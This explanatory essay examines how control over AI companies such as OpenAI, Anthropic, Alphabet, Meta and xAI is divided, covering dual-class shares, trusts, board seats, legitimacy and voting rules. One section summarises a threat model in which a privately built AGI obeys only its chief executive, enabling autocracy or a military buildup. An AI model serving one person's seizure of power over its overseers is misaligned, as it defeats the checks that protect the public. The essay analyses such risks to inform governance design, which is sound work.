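# Governing a Single AI Project with Several Stakeholders

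## What does it mean for several stakeholders to govern one AI project?

An AI project has multi-stakeholder governance when more than one party holds real power over it. An AI project here means one organisation or joint venture that trains and releases AI systems under a single chain of command, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its stakeholders are those who contribute to it or are materially affected by its work, including investors, staff, customers, governments, and members of the public who may never use its products. Only a minority of stakeholders hold control rights, which are powers to decide, block, appoint or remove that a court would enforce or that nobody can in practice get round.

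### One decision and the people around it

Suppose a company's AI project has finished training a model. In an internal safety test, the model helps a tester break into a protected computer network, which company policy treats as a failure. A competitor plans to launch in two weeks. The head of product wants to release the model with extra filters, and the head of safety testing wants three months to retrain it. Who has the authority to decide, who must be told about the test, and who can stop the release?

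In an ordinary company, the decision belongs to the chief executive, whom the board of directors appoints to run the business day to day. The exception is when the company's rules make a release a reserved matter, which management may not decide without the consent of a named body. The directors approve the largest commitments and can dismiss the chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and depend on management for most of what they know. Whether they hear about a failed test depends largely on the reporting rules they have set. Some boards have a committee for such news. Alphabet, Google's parent company, created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee.

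A share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on board members and a few major changes. Although shareholders are often called the company's owners, they cannot ordinarily order it to hold a model back. At the next meeting they can elect directors who would, but by then the model may have been public for months.

The law limits the directors' own freedom. Their fiduciary duties require them to make decisions carefully and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Courts give directors wide discretion, so a board would face little legal risk if it withheld the model because a disaster could ruin the company. Its legal position would be weaker if it did so purely to protect people outside the company, at lasting cost to shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider other interests.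 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of such a company may accept a loss to protect the public, but the public cannot make them do so, because Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets only shareholders sue over that balance.

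A purpose trust is another way to represent an interest besides profit. Its trustees run it to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Shared control is not unusual. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that fund a start-up usually take seats on its board, and how a board they control hires and fires senior managers and approves budgets. Several parties govern such a company, but those with power are mostly founders and investors. The hospital whose network the failed model could break into is also a stakeholder, but it has no part in the decision.

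### From being told to being in charge

The weakest right an outside party can hold is the right to be informed. For example, a government office might receive the test results before release. Even this right can be hard to get. In 2026, some of Meta's shareholders proposed that the company report on its oversight of AI data usage, and others proposed that it publish vote totals for each class of share. The board advised voting against both, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

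Consultation also gives stakeholders a chance to respond before a decision is made. For example, Meta's managers and directors spoke with more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its outstanding shares, about subjects that included AI. Such talks can change minds, but the company remains free to carry on as before.

A power to delay is valuable because, in a commercial race, losing three months can hurt a company more than a fine. Delay also gives objectors time to gather evidence, find allies or go to court. A staggered board delays hostile takeovers because only a third of its directors face election each year, so a buyer normally needs two annual elections to win a majority. KSL reports that Anthropic has provided for such a board once its founders' special voting share has lapsed.

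A veto lets a party block an action permanently, but not require one. Fan and Nguyen note that venture investors' preferred shares often include a veto over certain major corporate actions. In an AI project, someone with a veto over releases can keep a failed model off the market but cannot order its retraining, fund more safety work or replace a chief executive who proposes the same release again the next month.

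The power to appoint and remove directors gives indirect influence over all of those things, since directors choose the chief executive and can direct company policy. Anthropic's trust, for example, cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to act through the directors it elects. If those directors come to side with management, the trust must notice this before it can replace them.

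Outright ownership normally gives a party the most control. A party that holds every share and every vote can replace the whole board, rewrite the company's rules, sell the business or close it. Part ownership gives power only to the extent that the shares carry votes. Alphabet, for example, has a large class of stock, Class C, with no votes. A party that cares mainly about dangerous releases would be better off with a narrow veto over releases than with a tenth of the shares.

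A board seat can fall at different points in this order. An observer may attend and speak but not vote. A director who dissents alone on a board of seven has a vote but loses six to one. Even a director with the support of a solid majority cannot act on a test result that nobody has shown her.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, as Fan and Nguyen recount it, had several of these elements. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its work. The directors had full legal authority but complained that they lacked information. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, took no part in the meeting that removed Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees, who had no formal say in the matter, then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Their threat made the dismissal too damaging to sustain, and Altman had his job back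 within five days.

### Regulation, advice and shared control

People often confuse three ways for outsiders to influence a project. A good way to tell them apart is by what happens if an outsider objects to the release and management goes ahead anyway.

Shared control differs from regulation and advice in what follows when management releases a model over an objection. Under regulation, management has broken a rule that applies to every company of its kind. An agency or court may fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, often after the event. The regulator has no place in the company's chain of command and does not choose its chief executive. Under an advisory arrangement, such as a panel of users or an expert council, management has broken no law, though it may face embarrassment and the advisers may resign. Under shared control, the release needed the objector's consent, so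 management has acted without authority. The objector can go to court to enforce the company's own rules, or remove the people responsible if it also has that power.

The line between governing a company from outside and from inside can blur. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee, so the legislature would be creating a body inside the company. A government can also buy a stake. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration in June 2026. Such a stake would make the state a shareholder as well as a regulator, with whatever votes its shares carried.

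A promise from management fits under none of these headings. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well keep his word, but the pledge itself gives nobody else the power to hold him to it.

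### Votes without matching ownership

Founders of large technology companies have kept control mainly through dual-class shares. The company sells shares with fewer votes to the public, while founders and other insiders hold shares with more votes. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten.

If a fraction *s* of the voting shares carries ten votes each and the rest carry one, the ten-vote shares hold 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of all votes. They hold a majority when *s* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Meta recorded 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares present or represented at its annual meeting in May 2026. The Class B shares, with ten votes each, made up 16% of that total and carried 66% of the votes.

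Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, control 52% of Alphabet's votes while owning less than 11% of its voting stock, according to the shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the international investor network PRI. Neither man has a majority alone, so control depends on their agreeing. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to be elected. All ten directors stand for election every year, and shareholders may remove them with or without cause. Investors generally favour such rules because they make directors answer to shareholders, but Alphabet's directors answer chiefly to Page and Brin, who together hold most of the votes.

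At Meta, one person can decide a shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61% of the votes, according to the proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Under the proposal, Meta would phase out the extra votes that some shares carry, within seven years or on another timetable the board chooses. Meta's board replied in 2026 that the structure lets it and management focus on the long term, and that directors already provide robust independent oversight. The first argument has some force, because a chief executive whom investors cannot dismiss is freer to delay a profitable but dangerous model, though he is equally free to release it. The second is harder to accept, because the directors need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats.

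Elon Musk's control of xAI, the maker of the Grok models, goes further. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that he merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX went public that June. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that before the sale Musk held about 94% of the Class B shares and 85% of all votes. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lets the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk can therefore choose most of SpaceX's directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however many Class A shares the company issues. Founders who rely on ten-vote shares alone can lose control if their company issues enough new voting stock.

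SpaceX also told investors that only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon and that boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive, while a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. Outside shareholders also have little recourse in court. Mint describes one provision that bars lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and another that sends disputes to arbitration and rules out class actions. A 3% stake is worth roughly $53 billion at the offer-price valuation of about $1.77 trillion reported by The Tech Portal. Musk described a different balance for Tesla, his car company, which has one class of share.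 He said in 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

### Who stands behind the board

The table gives the position at five leading projects in late 2026.

| Project | Who appoints the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors; the founders' special share and Class A shares together elect three | The board; the trust can act only through its directors |
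| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's Class A and Class B shareholders; Page and Brin hold about 52% of votes | Alphabet's board for Alphabet's chief executive; Alphabet's management for DeepMind's |
| Meta | Class A and Class B shareholders, voting together; Zuckerberg holds about 61% of votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Class B holders elect a majority, and both classes together elect the rest; Musk controls the Class B vote | Class B holders, in effect Musk |

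OpenAI's arrangements are the hardest of the five to check, because the company submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes a board that works under the Foundation's oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the share held by Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes for the three directors whom the trust does not elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust's majority, so that majority may be less secure than it looks.

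If the failed safety test came before these boards, directors at four of the five companies would have much the same formal powers. They could tell the chief executive to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refused. These four companies differ in who could then punish the directors. At Alphabet it would be two founders who no longer run the company, and at Meta it would be the chief executive the directors had overruled. SpaceX's directors could also vote to hold a model back, but on the terms Wang and Binnie describe, they could not dismiss Musk for releasing it anyway.

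## Why should one person or one firm not control such a project alone?

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk hold their power lawfully, and many well-run companies have a controlling owner. Anyone who objects to a controlling owner at an AI project therefore needs a reason that would not apply equally to an ordinary company, such as a furniture maker. The table sets out four such reasons as premises and conclusions.

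| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Decisions about very capable AI affect nearly everyone. | Nearly everyone should have a say in those decisions. |
| Power | Command of very capable AI could become power over a whole society. Nobody should hold such power alone. | Nobody should command such AI alone. |
| Profit | Those who run a project gain from releasing a model. People judge a risk badly when they gain from taking it. | Those who gain should not be the only judges of the risk. |
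| Error | Whether a model is dangerous is a question with a right answer. A majority of competent, independent judges errs less often than one judge. | Several such judges should decide. |

### A say for everyone affected

The first argument against sole control applies the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote an early version from Justinian's Roman law code: what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the intuition that people without a say in the decisions that shape their lives are at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

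The principle is harder to apply to AI because the affected group has no clear boundary. Releasing the model that helped a tester break into a protected network could harm a hospital and its patients if a criminal got hold of it. The release would also matter to customers waiting for the product, employees who hold shares, and workers abroad whose employers might replace them. The company cannot list the affected people before it decides, because who is affected depends on the decision. If it holds the model back, the hospital is safe but the customers go without the product. The company can avoid this circularity by including everyone whom any of the available choices might affect.

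In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin took this reasoning to its logical conclusion. As Fung and Gray summarise his view, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl had seen the same consequence in 1970 and found it troubling. He thought the principle was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but it gave some support to a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in US elections.

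Eight billion people cannot vote on a model release due in two weeks. *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) points out that mass voting also came late in national democracies, so the lack of a global vote today is no reason to do nothing. People could have weaker kinds of influence, such as a rule that a company must hear objections or study how a release would affect outsiders. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby) examines, among other schemes, weighting votes by how much each person stands to lose. A hospital would then count for more than a casual user, although nobody could reliably measure the difference before the model came out.

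People affected by a project need a say in it even when those in charge mean well. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work in Botswana, where about $100 million for treatment and care helped to reduce deaths from AIDS. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and deaths of mothers in childbirth rose sharply. Some critics blame this on the foundation's high pay, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. They also say that the people who suffered had little chance to influence the foundation's decisions. The causal claim is open to dispute, but an AI company that means to benefit humanity could miss harms in the same way if it never hears from the people it affects.

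### Command of AI as political power

The second argument is that one-person rule could result from a privately built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen.

Whoever builds such a system has to decide whose instructions it will follow. Forethought argues that a company would by default align it either to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. If the system then speeds up AI research so much that its successors far surpass every rival, the project might automate nearly the whole economy or quickly build an army. Autocracy is then likely if the system obeys the chief executive personally. Even if it obeys the governing bodies, the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it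 or ignore it.

A board can normally dismiss a chief executive who ignores it, but only because other people act on the dismissal. Staff stop taking his orders, banks stop accepting his signature, and a court will enforce the decision if he refuses to leave. He would need far fewer of those people if AI systems did the staff's work and obeyed only him. In 2023, employees settled the dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive by threatening to leave, which AI systems that obeyed him would not do.

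All this depends on developers learning to make such systems reliably obedient, and on progress being fast and concentrated enough for one project to outrun the rest. Nobody can yet confirm either condition, and Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly. It thinks a private company's project is the least likely kind to become a world government, because the state can monitor the company and seize it. Seizing the company would protect the country from the chief executive but give the same system to whoever leads the state, which is one reason Forethought prefers a project that several democracies run together.

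If the scenario is right, ordinary board seats may offer little protection. A director's vote matters only if people carry out the board's decisions, so the check has to apply to the system itself, including who can change its instructions or copy it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions one possible mechanism, in which several parties hold keys and a set number of them together can remotely disable critical hardware.

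### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

OpenAI's founders argued about one-person control when the organisation was a small nonprofit. By 2017 they had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power, and they began to negotiate with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, about creating a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published messages from these negotiations during its legal fight with Musk, so it had a motive to be selective. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces the central exchange from the court record in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

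According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. In an email that September, he proposed a board with four directors appointed by investors in a round that he dominated. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three more seats. Other investors and independent directors would join later. If the board grew to sixteen, Musk's four seats would give him 25% of the votes.

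Under this plan, which appeared to share control, Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors and so held a majority. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his appointees could have stopped anyone from diluting that majority. He wrote that his initial control would "change quickly", but under these rules that would have depended on him.

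On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a mistake to let him become a dictator if he chose to. He had said he did not want such control, but they feared he would change his mind as the company got closer to AGI. They also doubted his claim that their freedom to leave was their greatest power, because by then the company would matter more than any individual. Musk ended the talks the same day.

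The letter is good evidence of what informed insiders believed, since they wrote it privately and risked losing a deal they badly wanted. It does not show how likely an AGI dictatorship was. Altman argued the same at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, saying AGI should not be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right about control.

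### Profit and judgement

Sutskever and Brockman also made an admission relevant to the third argument. They wrote that they had let "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. At the 2026 trial Brockman put the value of his OpenAI stake at about $30 billion, according to AP. Even honest people with that much at stake may find reassuring test results more convincing than alarming ones. One admission about one negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule, but legal systems guard against the same danger by keeping judges off cases in which they have money at stake.

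Profit can also lead owners to release a model recklessly even when they have estimated the risk accurately. Suppose releasing the failed model now would earn the owners $2 billion but carry a 2% chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. The owners would bear only $50 billion of that, because their company is worth no more. Their expected loss is $1 billion, so they expect to come out $1 billion ahead. The expected loss to everyone together is $6 billion, three times the $2 billion the owners would earn.

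A board member with no financial stake in the release could correct a biased estimate, and would also correct the incentive if her duty were to count everyone's losses. Adding investors or employees who hold shares would do neither. Disinterested members have their own bias, however, because a trustee who gains nothing from a useful model but is blamed for a harmful one has a motive to refuse to release either.

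### Are seven judges better than one?

The mathematical basis for the fourth argument is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question that has a correct answer. Each is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and adding people lowers its accuracy further.

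A board of seven has a correct majority when at least four members are right. The probability that four particular members are right and the other three wrong is *p*⁴(1 − *p*)³, or about 0.0065 when *p* is 0.7. There are 35 ways to pick those four, so the probability that exactly four members are right is 22.7%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Members who are right | Ways to pick them | Probability at *p* = 0.7 | Probability at *p* = 0.4 |
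|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 21 | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 7 | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Correct majority | | 87.4% | 29.0% |

Seven fairly good judges thus cut the error rate from 30% to about 13%, while seven poor ones, each right 40% of the time, raise it from 60% to 71%. A board that knows little about AI may be like the second group, in which case adding similar members would not help.

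Directors on real boards also don't judge independently, most often because they all read the same report. Suppose management's safety report is sound 80% of the time, and each director is right 80% of the time when the report is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each director is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of seven is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 87% expected if they judged independently. Even a board of seven hundred would do hardly any better, because a misleading report would mislead most of them at once, so a second source of information would help more than extra directors.

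Loyalty has a similar effect. If three of the seven always vote together, and the bloc is right 70% of the time, the board's accuracy falls to about 77%. If four always vote together, the other three never affect the result, and the board is exactly as accurate as the person the four follow.

The theorem covers only questions with a correct answer, such as whether the model can break into hospital networks. Whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of such a break-in is a question of values, and members can disagree about it without making an error.

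### The case for a single controller

Owners have a serious claim to control. Investors put in money on known terms, and they may be slower to fund the next project if someone changes those terms afterwards. Bostrom, who favours publicly traded AGI companies with shareholders around the world, argues that established property law may hold up better under strain than a newly invented scheme. Fung and Gray summarise the philosopher Anna Stilz's argument that churches, universities and companies can govern themselves legitimately without giving everyone an equal vote. Outsiders with a say may not share the group's purpose and can frustrate it. For example, customers on the board of a company founded to be cautious might vote for faster releases.

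These points support an owner's freedom to choose what to build, but they give much weaker support for exposing strangers to danger. A factory owner has no right to poison the river beside the factory, though the usual remedy is a law against pollution rather than seats on the board for the neighbours.

A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. If the chief executive alone approves a release that goes wrong, it is clear whom to dismiss or sue, but if seven directors approve it together, each can say that she relied on the other six. A single decision-maker can also act faster. Bostrom observes that international governance bodies are often slow and might not be able to run a competitive AGI project. Speed matters because a careful project that falls behind may leave the lead to a careless one, and because a company that finds criminals using its model may need to withdraw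 it within hours.

Another objection concerns who speaks for the public. Citizens choose their government and can vote it out, and Forethought considers democratic government the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. A person who represents "civil society" on an AI company's board usually has no such mandate. The people she speaks for did not choose her, cannot remove her and may never have heard of her. Giving seats to organised groups also favours those that organise best, such as a trade association over the patients of a small hospital. According to this objection, if such a board member blocks a release that an elected government has allowed, power has only moved from one unelected group to another.

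I don't think the all-affected principle fully answers that objection, but elected governments also don't represent everyone affected. By Bostrom's count, the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so most of the people an American model might harm have no vote there. An unelected board member cannot claim their consent either, but she can at most make sure that someone involved in the decisions has to consider them.

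### What makes a decision-maker legitimate?

The dispute over mandates is about legitimacy. A decision-maker is legitimate when others have good reason to accept its right to decide. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for the world although no worldwide electorate chose them. Those standards apply to an AI company only by analogy, because a firm that sells a chatbot doesn't govern anyone. The analogy is closer when the firm's decisions impose grave risks on people who cannot refuse them, and closer still if its systems give it political power.

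Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as a less demanding standard than justice. People who disagree about what is just still need to agree on which institutions to support, so an institution can deserve support without being ideal. It should not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better. Its conduct should also not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals, a standard they call integrity. Their example of a failure is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these standards it meets and the more fully it meets them.

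Shared control can help most with integrity. Suppose a company promises never to release a model that has failed a safety test. An independent director who sees the test results can notice a breach, and can stop it if she has a veto. A divided board has more difficulty meeting the benefit standard. If the board slows every decision without improving any, a single manager under good regulation would serve people better.

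Whether more oversight improves an institution depends on whom the institution answers to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its largest donor countries, and that this accountability may perpetuate its defects. Similarly, an AI company that gave board seats to three more investors would answer to more people, but still not to anyone it might harm.

Outsiders often cannot judge whether a release was safe, but they can tell whether the company lets them check. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders who are refused this to a used-car buyer whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They argue that an institution should lose the benefit of the doubt if it persistently withholds the information needed to judge it. They also want outsiders to be able to challenge who oversees the institution and by what standards, which is a reason not to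 create an AI trust that can never change its membership rules.

Shared control cannot supply consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they do not think this is enough, partly because democracies tend to neglect foreigners. They would leave monitoring to a wide range of independent groups and most of the punishment to legislatures. Under this arrangement, an unelected representative at an AI project has a stronger claim to see the test results than to veto the release. She would need a law authorising the veto, or the owners' agreement.

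### Where regulation or competition would be enough

The all-affected principle, taken alone, mostly supports regulation. Elected governments, public hearings and duties to study harm can give people influence without a seat on any board. If outsiders do get a formal say, it makes sense to limit it to a short list of decisions. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could have no limits on who votes but would still need limits on what they vote about. OpenAI's published emails show that Altman suggested a short list of this kind in 2015, when he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

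The power argument gives some support to competition, because it is harder for one project to dominate several others of similar strength. But competition fails once a project pulls far ahead, and regulation fails if the project becomes stronger than the state, so the argument also calls for divided control inside the project. It does not require those who share control to represent the public. Two founders who distrust each other can check each other's power. Sutskever and Brockman credited OpenAI's early success partly to Altman having been a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk.

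Competition strengthens the profit motive for releasing early, because owners stand to lose more money by waiting when a rival is about to launch. Liability law can make owners pay for harm, but only up to what they own. If the harm could exceed that, someone without a financial stake has to agree to the release. A licensing agency could do this as well as a director could, if it had the expertise and saw the results in time.

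The jury theorem supports having several competent and independent judges, whether on a board or an outside panel, but it does not support including stakeholders as such. It also shows why several competing companies are no substitute for such a group. Suppose seven companies each have the same dangerous model, and each independently makes the right decision to hold it back with probability 0.7. All seven hold it back only 8% of the time, because one company's mistake is enough to release it. If each company instead had a seven-member board as good as the one in the table, the figure would rise to 39%. To do better, the companies would need a rule that bound all seven.

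## Who should have a seat, and how should votes and vetoes be divided?

A company that agrees to share control still has to choose who will share it and how many of them must agree on a decision. Either choice can leave control unshared in practice. A director who owes her seat to the chief executive adds little independence, and even one chosen by outsiders may never cast a deciding vote.

### Five ways to fill a seat

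According to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), representation requires that people can authorise someone to act for them and hold that person to account afterwards. Methods of filling a seat differ mainly in who can do these two things.

If the company appoints the members, they answer to its managers or directors. Management can abuse this by picking people who already agree with it, or by declining to reappoint anyone who has been difficult. The choice of members can also contribute to a board's failure, as it did when Google gave two seats on its AI ethics council to people so controversial that staff petitioned to remove them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a special formation committee should often choose the first members, as one did for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. It would allow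 removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member had made. Reappointment can weaken that protection, and a single long term would avoid the problem. Members of Meta's board serve for three years and may serve two further terms, so anyone who wants to stay has a reason to please whoever decides on renewals.

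Members elected by a constituency, such as the staff, answer to the people who voted for them. Whoever defines the constituency can often settle the result in advance, for example by giving votes to a large sales team whose bonuses depend on the next launch. If few people vote, a small organised group can win. Some technology bodies openly tie seats to money. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) describes the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for shared AI software, where each company in the most expensive membership tier appoints one board member. All the companies in the next tier share one representative.

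A government appointee answers to the minister who chose her and, through the minister, to voters. Ministers can use such seats to reward supporters, or to press the project into serving the ruling party or the army. For a project directly controlled by the US government, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts. The board's authority would come from Congress, so the officials running the project could not dissolve it by themselves. Requiring expertise also limits patronage, although somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert.

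On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members choose their successors. *How to design an AI ethics board* favours this method for later appointments, because a company that filled the vacancies could gradually change the board's direction. However, no outsider can replace members who appoint their friends or drift away from the board's purpose. Any mistake in choosing the first members may also last for decades. Lifetime appointments make mistakes even harder to correct. The two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, hold their posts for life and have ultimate authority over its direction.

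Citizens chosen at random for a panel answer to nobody, but management cannot pack the panel if it doesn't control the draw. Management can still influence the panel by writing the briefing papers or choosing the expert witnesses. People with spare time are also more likely to accept an invitation. Random selection works poorly for filling a few board seats. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, nine randomly chosen directors will include nobody from it 39% of the time (0.9⁹), while a panel of a hundred would almost always include some. AI developers have used citizen panels to advise on how models should behave, and a panel could also elect or dismiss a few directors on the public's behalf.

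A body can combine these methods so that no single appointer controls it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes a veto body of eight to ten members for research institutions. Researchers would elect two or three members, affected communities would appoint another two or three, and university faculties would appoint ethicists and a lawyer. All would have equal votes, but three community members on a body of eight would need two allies for a majority. The proposal also gives the community members stipends, training and access to independent lawyers, all at the institution's expense. Without that help, a nurse representing patients would be at a disadvantage when arguing about test results with people who study them full time.

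### People who cannot choose a representative

Future people cannot authorise or remove a representative. A trustee can try to speak for them, but they cannot correct her if she misjudges what they would want. One honest trustee might delay a model to avoid a disaster, while another might speed it up because it could help discover medicines. A trustee has the strongest case for intervening when a decision is irreversible, because later generations could not repair the mistake. That supports giving her a power to delay irreversible acts more than a general vote on company business. Wales has given a similar role to a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' actions and make recommendations but cannot overturn their decisions.

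People abroad could choose representatives, but they have no common electorate. Their governments could appoint members for them, though a dictator's appointee would speak for the dictator. Governments would also need to agree on how many votes each country should have. One vote per country favours people in small countries, while votes in proportion to population favour people in large ones. Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, explained the second effect in 1946. If voters form their opinions independently, one person's chance of deciding how her country votes is inversely proportional to the square root of its population. In a country with a hundred times as many people, that chance is a tenth as large, so ten times as many votes make up for it. Real voters share parties and newspapers, so this square-root rule is only a rough guide. Where there are two main groups, a double majority avoids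 the problem of dividing votes between them by requiring a proposal to win within each, as the Global Fund does with the donors and recipients of its health grants.

Some groups are too scattered to organise. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) gives the example of people who donate to Oxfam for famine relief, who cannot see how their money is spent and are too dispersed to supervise Oxfam's managers as owners would. A nonprofit partly solves this by forbidding those in control to take the earnings, which leaves them less reason to cheat the donors. The same rule could protect hospital patients whom an AI model might harm, but not from a careless or overambitious manager, because it gives nobody the power to dismiss that manager on their behalf.

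Technology might make such groups easier to organise. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes software that would vote for small shareholders, explain each vote and learn from their corrections. A patients' group could use similar software to instruct its director. Renting the software from the company the director oversees would be unwise.

### How many votes should a decision need?

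The standard model of voting rules comes from the economists James Buchanan (not the Buchanan who wrote about legitimacy with Keohane) and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a rule before she knows which disputes will arise or which side she will take. She weighs two disadvantages. The first is the harm that other members may do her by outvoting her. This harm falls as the required number of votes, *k*, rises, and it is zero under unanimity because she can block any proposal.

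The second cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with *k*, most steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs only a few supporters, its backers can turn to someone else if a member demands too much, but when it needs everyone, each member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Suppose that a board of nine needs *k* votes to pass a decision, and that the burden of reaching a decision is (*k* − 4)². Suppose also that the expected harm to an outvoted member is 2(9 − *k*) for a decision the board can easily reverse, such as the price of a product, and 8(9 − *k*) for an irreversible one. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is irreversible because anyone could then copy them and run the model.

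| Votes required, *k* | Cost of deciding | Harm, reversible act | Total | Harm, irreversible act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | **9** | 32 | 33 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 28 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 8 | **24** |
| 9 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

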